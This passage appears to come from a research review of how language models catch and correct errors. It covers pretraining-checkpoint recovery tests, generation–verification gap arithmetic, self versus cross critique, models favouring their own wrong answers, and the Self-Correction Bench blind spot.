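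In the tests of situational reflection, another model usually introduced the error. For GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 turned each correct solution into a short program, changed the program in one of seven ways, such as leaving out a step, and turned the result back into prose. In one problem, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The altered solution left out the mechanic and gave a total of $80. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint generated a question about what it had done wrong, then added the missing $150 and answered $230. In the tests of self-reflection, the wrong reasoning came from the checkpoint's own earlier attempt.

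Any correct final answer counted as a recovery, even if the checkpoint's output contained no mention of a mistake. A model-based classifier separately identified outputs that explicitly noted an error. It had few false positives but missed 24% to 39% of the cases that people had marked.

The correlations in the table below show how consistently each measure rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line increase, and 0 means no linear trend.

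| Task set | Checkpoints with at least one recovery, of 40 (planted / own) | Correlation for accuracy (planted / own) | Correlation for openly flagging an error (planted / own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 / 35 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.88 |
| CruxEval, predict the input | 31 / 21 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| CruxEval, predict the output | 40 / 22 | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.78 / 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 40 / 28 | 0.84 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.75 |
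| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 / 26 | 0.84 / 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 40 / 22 | 0.72 / 0.09 | 0.49 / 0.73 |

Checkpoints recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 pairs of task set and checkpoint, and from at least one of their own errors in 154. On GSM8K, recoveries from planted errors rose steadily with more pretraining, but recoveries from the checkpoints' own errors rose only weakly. Open flagging rose fairly steadily for both kinds of error.

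However, flagging an error is easier than finding it. In an example that Shah and colleagues classify as open reflection, the planted solution concluded that a delivery needs 0.0375 trucks. The checkpoint objected that this is not a whole number and rounded it down to 0.037. Every test item also contained wrong reasoning, so a checkpoint that objected to everything would have had a perfect flagging rate. Ruling this out would have required putting "Wait," after correct answers too.

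They did test how much the word itself contributed, using the planted errors in GSM8K-Platinum. Without it, checkpoints still recovered from some errors, and did so more often with more pretraining. With the stronger prompt "Wait, I made a mistake", they recovered much more often. Accuracy with "Wait," alone fell in between, and followed a simple formula:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

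Here *e* is the rate at which the checkpoint openly flags an error after "Wait,". The other two terms are its accuracy when told that there is a mistake and its accuracy from silent recoveries when given no prompt. In other words, once a checkpoint had flagged a planted error, it did about as well as if someone had told it about the mistake.

Another measurement shows why a prompt is useful. After misleading reasoning, the checkpoints generally assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer that matched the reasoning than to the correct one. The gap shrank as pretraining went on and almost disappeared for some of the largest checkpoints. This fits the earlier suspicion that the most likely line after a wrong result is one that uses it, and suggests that more pretraining weakens this tendency.

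### Why the comparison is uneven

The gap between planted and own errors could reflect a difference in question difficulty rather than a failure of the skill to carry over. To give all checkpoints of one size the same test, Shah and colleagues kept only the questions that all of them had answered wrongly. For the 32-billion-weight model, that left 68 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. This removed any question that became easy during pretraining, because some later checkpoint answered it correctly. One would expect recoveries to increase with training on those questions, so removing them could produce a low correlation even if checkpoints treated their own errors the same as others' errors. The planted errors covered nearly all of the questions, including the easy ones.

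Faulty answer keys could add to the problem, because a checkpoint's correct answer is marked wrong every time. This probably matters little here, since the correlation is almost as low on the cleaned-up version of GSM8K.

The numbers of questions also differ. If a checkpoint recovers from an error with probability *r*, its chance of at least one recovery in *n* independent attempts is:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-r)^n$$

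With a recovery rate of 1%, the chance of seeing at least one recovery is about 50% for 68 questions and practically 100% for the 9,070 versions of GSM8K problems with planted errors. The difference between 231 and 154 is therefore very weak evidence about whose errors are easier to correct.

The flagging results are less affected, because a checkpoint can flag an answer as wrong without being able to solve the problem. They are better evidence that pretraining makes a model more likely to question its own work. But there are no correct answers for comparison, so some of the rise could be a growing tendency to object after "Wait," whether or not the answer is wrong.

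A fairer test would use questions that a checkpoint answers correctly some of the time. Researchers could sample several of its answers to each question, keep a wrong one, and pair it with an equally plausible wrong answer from another source. They could also include correct answers to measure how often the checkpoint objects to them. Any remaining gap in recovery would come from the source of the error, because the questions would be identical.

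### Later comparisons

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a method that would help with such a test. It slightly edits each question, collects the model's answers to the edited version, and presents them as answers to the original. This produces wrong answers in the model's own style even on questions it would normally get right. Asking the model to reflect helped when its usual accuracy was below about 50% on hard questions or about 20% on easy ones. Above those levels, reflection did more harm than good. Difficulty therefore matters for self-correction, but the experiment did not compare the model's errors with anyone else's.

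Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, did make that comparison. They had Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model, answer trivia questions and then judge whether an answer was right. It accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. They summarise its ability to tell the two apart as:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the rate at which the model accepts correct answers, *F* is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and *z* converts each rate to standard deviations of a normal distribution. A score of 0 means the model cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible ones the researchers had planted, and 5.08 when the planted answers were unrelated to the question. The published figures imply that it accepted roughly 31% of the plausible planted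 answers, less than half the rate for its own mistakes.

Difficulty could still explain this gap. Gemma's own errors were all on questions it had failed, but it knew the answer to about three quarters of the questions overall. Suppose the planted answers were spread over known and unknown questions in that proportion, and a model accepted 68% of wrong answers to questions it had failed, whoever wrote them, and 19% on questions it knew. That model would also accept about 31% of the planted answers. Settling this would require comparing how often Gemma accepts planted errors and its own errors on the failed questions alone.

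Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) matched errors more closely in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small post-trained models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. The researchers masked the errors themselves. They then gave each model partial solutions that ended in either an inserted error or an error made by a sibling model trained only on correct solutions.

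On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of the sibling's. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of the sibling's. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the sibling's multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of inserted ones. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

Unfamiliar kinds of mistake cannot explain the drop. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 inserted errors at each of 100 places where a sibling had gone wrong, and the samples included the sibling's exact mistake at least 95% of the time. The models may instead have learned to recognise random errors in places where errors would not normally occur. Real errors tend to occur where the model itself gives the wrong step a high probability. Those places are also harder, so this comparison does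 not fully remove the difficulty problem. But the drop also occurred in sudoku, where the researchers consider checking a move much easier than finding one.

Ye and colleagues showed that retry data, which contains inserted errors, can teach self-correction to models built from scratch around one kind of mistake. But Wu and colleagues used post-trained models and more varied mistakes, and got little or no gain in accuracy on multiplication and a gain of about 10% on sudoku for two of the three models.

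Tsui's paired trials match the errors exactly, but they too use post-trained models. It is still unknown how a base model would treat its own and others' errors on equally hard questions.

### How often base models reconsider unprompted

In Shah and colleagues' main tests, the researchers supplied the "Wait," that a model working alone would have to produce. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reconsidered its working on about 0.6% of the 500 problems in the MATH500 benchmark. A version fine-tuned for reasoning did so almost every time.

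They then gave the base model the start of the reasoning version's working, cut off just before that version wrote "wait". With this start, the base model reconsidered in 18.6% of cases. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability from pretraining but rarely used it. The evidence is weaker for catching errors specifically. The working came from another model, and its hesitant style may itself make "wait" more likely. Reasoning models also often write "wait" after a correct answer and then confirm it.

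Experiments on the models' internals also suggest that having an ability is separate from using it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a pattern in a base model's activations linked to backtracking. Adding this pattern to the reasoning version's activations made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations did not make the base model backtrack. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), researchers let a base model generate the text and used a classifier taken from a reasoning model to decide when to switch on each kind of reasoning step. They treat the steps as abilities the base model already has, and the timing as what the reasoning model learned.

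This is hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' experiment, where LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method, could not add self-correction to an already pretrained model. The pretraining text may explain the difference. Their error-free model had never seen anyone retract a step, so fine-tuning had to teach the skill from scratch. Ordinary web text includes at least some writers who change their minds on the page, so a model trained on it may only need to learn when to do the same.

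## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it, and whose answer it is

A model that does review its answer may still approve the mistake. According to the argument's third premise, this should be fairly rare, because judging an answer is easier than producing it.

### What a check is worth

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put a number on the premise. They start with a generator *f*, which gives each possible answer to a question a probability, and a verifier *g*, which gives each answer a score. A weight function *w* turns the scores into weights. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Multiplying the generator's probabilities by these weights, and rescaling them to add up to 1, produces a new distribution over answers, $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$. The generation–verification gap is the improvement from the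 old distribution to the new one:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

*J* is the expected quality of an answer, which equals accuracy when answers are either right or wrong. When a model checks its own answers, *f* and *g* are the same model, and Song and colleagues shorten gap(*f*, *f*) to gap(*f*).

Take a generator that is right 60% of the time and a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 54 are right, or 82%, so the gap is 22 percentage points. More generally, if *a* is the generator's accuracy and, as before, *H* and *F* are the rates at which the verifier accepts right and wrong answers:

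$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers} = \frac{aH}{aH + (1-a)F}$$

Only the ratio of *H* to *F* matters. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the accuracy at 60%, however strict it is.

Now suppose the verifier shares some of the generator's errors because both have the same gap in their knowledge. It accepts 90% of the wrong answers that come from this gap, but still only 30% of the other wrong answers.

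| Share of wrong answers that come from a shared error | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy of accepted answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 81.8 | 21.8 |
| A quarter | 45 | 75.0 | 15.0 |
| Half | 60 | 69.2 | 9.2 |
| All | 90 | 60.0 | 0 |

The verifier in the bottom row would still reject 70% of wrong answers from another source, so it is useless only for checking this generator's answers. A model that checks its own answers risks the same problem, unless its errors are chance slips that it would not repeat.

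The arithmetic also assumes that the generator is right 60% of the time on each question. If it is always right on 60 questions and always wrong on the other 40, drawing more answers cannot help, because every answer to those 40 will be wrong. The check is then useful only for deciding which answers to withhold. Song and colleagues therefore list variation among a model's answers as a separate condition for self-improvement.

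In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define verifier gain as the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. Simply counting correct verdicts can mislead, because if a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything gives 90% correct verdicts and adds nothing. They compared verifier gain with the improvement from actual resampling for 144 pairs of models, letting the generator try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. The gain predicted the real improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

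### Where checking is easier, and where it is not

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of tasks. Checking brought the largest gains in sudoku, school and competition mathematics, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle solved by finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It brought smaller gains on questions about science, social science and common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Song and colleagues likewise found that most models gained nothing from checking their own answers to questions that test factual recall. The smallest models gained nothing in mathematics either, although they could solve some of the problems.

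Matrix multiplication was also among the tasks with small gains. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product, although one does exist. To check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a model can pick a random vector *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far fewer multiplications and will usually expose an error. The model has to use this check to benefit from it, as with the digit sum that rules out 92 chairs.

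In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, for example that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. After further training on unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to state the invented ones but kept more of the ability to recognise them. People can also often pick a name from a list when they cannot recall it.

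The same pattern appears in large commercial models for real facts that the web covers only moderately well. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. The formula gives an accuracy of 87% for accepted answers, a gap of 37 points over the original 50%.

The form of the questions may be one reason checking helps so much here and so little in the other experiments. Several of the knowledge tests that Lu and colleagues used are multiple-choice, so a model already answers them by recognising the right option, and checking can add little. The other reason is where the wrong answers come from. Davidson and colleagues produced the false basketball scores by altering the true ones. The 37 points would apply to GPT-5.4's own answers only if it could reject its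 own wrong scores as easily. It probably can't, since it gave those scores because it found them likely. Davidson and colleagues define the two cases separately and mainly study the one in which a user supplies the answer.

Models can have trouble judging factual answers even with the relevant text in front of them. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) tested two models on four sets of questions about a supplied passage. Each model answered from the passage and then judged its own answer with the passage still available. On three of the four sets, the models were better at answering than at judging. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several pieces of information. The models attended to the passage three to five times less while judging than while answering, and they barely attended to the answer they were judging.

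This result is poor compared with a judge that approves all of a model's answers, which gives a correct verdict exactly as often as the model answers correctly. A model whose verdicts are correct less often than its answers would judge more accurately by approving everything. Its verdicts may still be useful. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, then accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Only 74% of its verdicts are correct, but 86% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 80% of all its answers. So a model can judge less accurately than it answers and still gain from judging, as long as it can retry the questions whose answers it rejects.

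Evidence from other tasks is just as mixed. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking than at solving in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. They are better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they miss small errors in otherwise correct solutions. By contrast, Sieker and Zarrieß's *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* found that many models are substantially better at judging whether a remark is appropriate in context than at producing appropriate remarks.

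Models can be better at checking difficult proofs than at writing them, even when the proofs are their own. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. Each model then marked its own steps. On most problems, a model marked a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right, so it did better than if it had approved every step. The marking rules helped, because a step that relied on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong. A model that found one mistake could therefore get several later verdicts right without finding another.

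The third premise is therefore true of only some tasks. Even where answers are generally easier to check than to produce, a model's own wrong answers may be unusually hard to check.

### Self-critique and cross-critique

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to compare self-critique and cross-critique directly in *RealCritic*. They gave six models a question and a solution, asked for a critique and a corrected solution, and scored only the correction. In self-critique, the solution was the model's own. In cross-critique, it came from a pool of other models, and the researchers chose the solutions so that about half were right. The table shows average accuracy over eight sets of mathematics and science questions.

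| Model | Answering alone (%) | After self-critique (%) | After cross-critique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |

Self-critique changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +3.3 percentage points, and only o1-mini, the one reasoning model in the group, improved. Cross-critique raised accuracy by between 5.1 and 15.6 points above the supplied solutions' 50% accuracy. These results might seem to suggest that models improve others' answers but make their own worse.

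The two sets of figures have different starting points, though. GPT-4o scores 5.1 points above the supplied solutions after critiquing them, but it would have scored 8.6 points above them by answering the questions itself. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini did better with a supplied solution than they did alone. For the other four models, the ability to solve the problems can explain the gain from cross-critique, even if they have no skill at criticism.

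The rates of successful correction have a similar problem. In self-critique, the models usually corrected fewer than 5% of all solutions, compared with 30% to 45% in cross-critique on the easier sets. But GPT-4o solved 94.9% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems on its own, so self-critique could have corrected at most 5.1% of its solutions. In cross-critique, half of the solutions were wrong, on questions that GPT-4o could nearly always answer.

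Even o1-mini's improvement is hard to interpret. Before self-critique, it scored oddly low on two sets, with 68% where the other models scored 87% to 94% and 20% where they scored 40% to 46%. Self-critique raised its scores to roughly where the others had started. The model may have found real mistakes, or it may have rewritten its answers in a format the scoring program could parse. Song and colleagues warn that a change of format can look like self-improvement.

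Two results hold despite these objections. Five of the six models did worse on average when asked to criticise their own work, so their critiques spoiled more right solutions than they fixed wrong ones. The losses were largest on specialised science questions, where GPT-4o dropped 17 points on one set. This fits the finding that checking is least useful where it takes specialist knowledge.

### Verifiers from the same family and from other families

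Lu and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale and separated checking from correcting. Their verifier received a question and an answer, reasoned about them, and then judged the answer correct or incorrect. For the main comparison, they used 21 post-trained models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in the other families.

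Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, a little larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers. They also accepted wrong answers from themselves and their family more often, though they accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often. The newest models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers and the most from checking those of others.

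Shared errors would explain this, and Lu and colleagues provide some evidence for them. They measured the similarity of two models' solutions by converting each solution into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions. Models with more similar solutions accepted each other's wrong answers more often, both within and between families. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

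But part of the difference in gain is arithmetic. Take the verifier from the example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it checks a generator that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 96%, a gain of 6 points. If it checks one that is right 40% of the time, accuracy rises to 67%, a gain of 27 points. The verifier is equally strict in both cases, but the second generator leaves more room for improvement. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, while the answers it checks from other families come from both strong and weak models. We would therefore expect strong models to gain less from checking themselves even if they treated every wrong answer the same. Song and colleagues saw the same dependence in base models, where the gap grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's. They also define a relative gap, which divides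 the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible.

The rate of accepting wrong answers avoids this objection, but it can make a model that checks its work well look bad at checking. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If these phrases mark real checks, the newer models had already removed the errors they could detect. Suppose a model first gets 40 of 100 answers wrong, then notices and fixes 28 of them as it writes. Its check missed the other 12, so a second check of the same kind would accept most of them, even though the model had caught 70% of its original errors.

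Lu and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to check a strong reasoning model's answers should use a model that solves problems differently, and this advice holds in any case.

### When the author is simply harder to catch

These comparisons also have to account for how hard each author's mistakes are to spot, whether or not the author hid them intentionally. Pandit and colleagues' olympiad proofs show that this can matter a lot. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged steps written by all three.

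Gemini rejected a smaller share of wrong steps in its own proofs than in either of the other models' proofs, and it accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. This suggests that Gemini goes easy on itself, but GPT-5 also rejected the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's proofs, so the low rejection rate is at least partly because Gemini's mistakes are harder to catch. All three verifiers, including Claude, found Claude's mistakes the easiest to catch. A researcher who tested only Claude would therefore conclude that models are harder on their own work than on other models'.

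Part of the explanation may be that models that are better at math make subtler mistakes. Claude was the weakest of the three authors, with only 4 of its 72 proofs free of errors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 wrote more error-free proofs than Gemini and its mistakes were easier to catch. The verifier's strength also matters. Weaker models in the study marked almost every step as correct, whoever had written it, so their verdicts could differ little between authors.

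To test whether a model judges its own errors differently from those of other models, researchers need every verifier to judge errors from every author model. Otherwise, they can't separate that difference from how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each author model's errors are.

### Six models and their own errors about medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, with about 4 to 8 billion weights each, on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether a lung looks abnormal. When the models checked their own answers in a new conversation, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones.

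For the main comparison, the researchers collected every wrong answer that the six models had given on five datasets, 20,394 in total, and had all six models judge each one. This produced 122,364 verdicts. The prompt was always the same and did not reveal which model had written the answer. Jin and colleagues then fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha_v + \beta_g + \delta_d + \gamma_v \cdot [g = v] + \text{terms for the question}$$

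α describes how readily verifier *v* accepts wrong answers in general, β describes how convincing generator *g*'s errors are to all verifiers, and δ accounts for the dataset. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own answer and 0 otherwise, so γ captures any additional effect of a model judging its own errors. In the olympiad example, the subtlety of Gemini's mistakes would be part of β, not γ.

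The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that a verifier treats its own answers no differently from another model's. All six were clearly above 1, ranging from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier would accept another model's wrong answer to a question half of the time, it would accept its own wrong answer 70% of the time with an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% of the time with 8.53.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers used 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. This let them measure separately, for right and wrong answers, how much more often a verifier accepts its own answers than other models' answers.

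| Verifier | Odds ratio for accepting own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own right answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 19 | 5 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 | 6 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14 | 13 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | 36 | 10 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | 13 | 14 |

On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when those answers were wrong than when they were right. Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for their own answers cannot fully explain how the models treat their own errors. But without Gemma 4 the average difference would be about 3 points, and Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, so the safer conclusion is that all six models favour their own answers, right or wrong. This is similar to self-preference in models used as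 judges, although here a verifier is given only one answer at a time.

The main result is the best evidence so far that models find their own errors harder to catch than other models' errors, even after accounting for differences in leniency and subtlety. One problem from the Gemma 3 trivia experiment partly remains. A model's own errors are all on questions it failed, while other models' errors include some on questions it got right. The statistical model includes a term for how each verifier treats each question, which should account for some of this difference but probably not all of it.

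The models were also small, and answers about medical images seem especially hard to check. In a separate comparison, five models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 points more often than wrong answers about ordinary images. The sizes of these effects are therefore weak evidence about the best models of 2026 or about mathematics.

### Missing knowledge or leniency

A model might accept its own wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to spot the error, or because it has the knowledge but applies too low a standard. Training a model to judge its own work strictly, as DeepSeek did with its mathematical model DeepSeekMath-V2, can raise that standard, but strictness alone does not supply missing knowledge, such as how to read a scan.

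The measure *d′* from the trivia experiment with Gemma 3 distinguishes a verifier that has become more lenient from one that has lost knowledge. The verifier from the first example accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.8. If it became more lenient without losing any knowledge, both rates would rise, for example to 98% and 60%, and *d′* would stay at 1.8. If it lost knowledge instead, it might accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and *d′* would fall to 1.0. Both verifiers accept 60% of wrong answers, so an experiment that contains only wrong answers, such as the one with 122,364 verdicts on medical images, cannot distinguish them.

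Including right answers helps, but it isn't enough to establish that models are lenient toward their own work. The six medical models accepted more of their own right answers as well as more of their own wrong ones. Leniency could explain this, but a verifier with no bias toward its own work would produce the same pattern if it simply solved the problem again and accepted any answer that matched its own. It would accept most of its own answers, right or wrong, because it tends to reach the same answer twice, and it would reject other models' right answers whenever it got the question wrong itself. Lu and colleagues' results on post-training are ambiguous for the same reason. After post-training, Qwen models that checked their own answers accepted more of both the right and the wrong ones.

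A more direct way to test for missing knowledge is to hide the answer and have the model solve the problem again, since a model cannot be lenient towards an answer it does not see. Jin and colleagues did this for 1,503 wrong answers. The models got the right answer only 8.3% of the time, made the same or a compatible error 75.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong or unclear answer in the rest. If leniency were the main problem, the models would have done much better on a fresh attempt, so for most of these errors they did not have a better answer to compare with their own.

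In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues found across 11 models and 21 tasks that the ability to answer questions is only weakly correlated with the ability to judge answers. They propose that a judge first answer the question itself and use its answer as a reference. This makes sense for judging others' answers. But when the medical models used the method on their own answers, they accepted between 83% and 95% of the wrong ones, depending on the dataset, because their reference contained the same error. They accepted fewer wrong answers when they judged without a reference.

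Still, a model that fails to solve a problem again might have been able to catch the error. The third premise assumes that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, and Jin and colleagues made checking somewhat easier with a method called MirageCheck. The model answers again without seeing its first answer, then works out what visual detail would decide between the two. In a new call, the model looks for that detail without being shown either answer, and in a final call it decides which answer the observation supports. The average share of wrong answers that the models accepted fell from about 73% to 40%.

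Most of this came from the models being stricter. The published averages imply that they also accepted fewer right answers, about 62% instead of 84%. From these averages, *d′* is roughly 0.4 for ordinary checking and 0.6 for MirageCheck. The models had some knowledge that ordinary checking left unused, but even with MirageCheck they could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

Missing knowledge explains other results less well. In Bandyopadhyay's experiment, the passage contained the information needed, but the models' attention suggested that they used it less when judging than when answering. Attention is only an indirect sign of what a model uses, but the pattern looks more like careless checking than missing knowledge. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models check more accurately when given explicit criteria, which need not add any facts about the problem.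 Davidson and colleagues found a particularly clear case when they changed some of their invented facts and trained the models further. The models then gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct too, so they had the knowledge needed to answer but did not apply it when checking.

These three experiments show that models can be too ready to accept wrong answers, but none compares a model's own errors with anyone else's, so they do not show that models accept their own more readily. The comparisons between authors change the answer along with the author, which also changes how much the verifier knows about the answer. Tsui's paired trials avoid this problem by keeping the error the same.

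## The same error in the user's turn and in the model's own

If a model corrects an error in the user's turn but leaves the identical error in its own, it must know how to fix it. The argument's fourth premise is that the model also applies its ability to correct errors to its own text. If that is true, results should be similar in both places.

### Paired trials

Tsui published Self-Correction Bench in July 2025 and has since revised it. Each item consists of a question and a wrong answer. In the external trial, the user's turn contains both, and the model replies. In the internal trial, the user's turn contains only the question, and the model continues from the wrong answer, which is placed at the start of its own reply. In the published example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model explained in the external trial that the answer is 2, but in the internal trial it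 ended its turn without correcting the error.

The items come from three datasets. The easiest has 286 simple questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are one step off or reversed. The second has 1,313 items, each a solution to a GSM8K problem in which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake and carried it through to a wrong answer. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes made by a language model other than the one being tested.

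Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{internal}}}{A_{\text{external}}}$$

*A* is the share of items on which the model reaches the correct final answer despite the error. If the model never reaches it in the external trials, the blind spot counts as 0. One model in the study reached the correct answer on 0.363 of the internal trials and 0.556 of the external ones, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, meaning it corrected errors in its own turn about 35% less often than errors in the user's turn.

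Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy, including trials in which Tsui added a word after the error in the model's turn.

| Position of the error | Simple questions (%) | GSM8K problems (%) | Harder problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
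| Model's turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

Results varied widely between models. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected only 0.4%. Two commercial models that accepted prefilled answers also had blind spots, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The effect also appeared outside mathematics. Four models averaged 62.8% on puzzles about logical deduction and tracking objects as people swap them.

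Because the blind spot is a ratio, similar scores can reflect very different gaps between external and internal accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.97 on the GSM8K problems, with an accuracy of 65.2% in external trials and 1.9% in internal ones, a difference of 63 percentage points. It scored 0.89 on the harder problems, but the difference there was only 16 points because it rarely solved them even when the error was in the user's turn.

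The two trials differ in more than who seems to have made the mistake. In the external trial, the model starts a new turn and has to write something, and a user who asks and answers a question in the same message seems to want the answer checked. In the internal trial, the answer is already complete, so the likeliest next token may be the end-of-turn marker. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary role and turn position independently.

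The trials cannot show whether the model leaves the error uncorrected because the text is its own or because the answer seems finished. The fourth premise fails in either case, because a real answer to a user is also in the assistant's turn and also seems finished.

### What ordinary fine-tuning data leaves out

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. The first evidence is a count of words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "No" and "Hmm". In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained none of these words, and an example at the 95th percentile contained only one. In two datasets of reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Some of this difference is due to length, because reasoning models write far more per example. But a model trained on the ordinary datasets would still see very few corrections.

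The models' replies followed the same pattern, with 179.5% more of these words on the GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's turn than when it was in the model's own. Models trained this way can evidently produce these words, but they do so mainly when the error is someone else's.

To test the explanation, Tsui used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 samples of reasoning models' working. This cut its average blind spot by 76.0%.

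| Test items | Accuracy, error in model's turn (%) | Accuracy, error in user's turn (%) | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 13.6 → 61.9 | 79.7 → 67.8 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
| GSM8K problems | 1.9 → 36.3 | 65.2 → 55.6 | 0.97 → 0.35 |
| Harder problems | 2.0 → 23.2 | 18.1 → 29.5 | 0.89 → 0.21 |

Part of the fall in the blind spot ratio came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. If accuracy in the external trials on GSM8K had stayed at 65.2%, the ratio after fine-tuning would have been 0.44 instead of 0.35. But most of the improvement is real, since the model became much better at correcting errors in its own turn on all three datasets.

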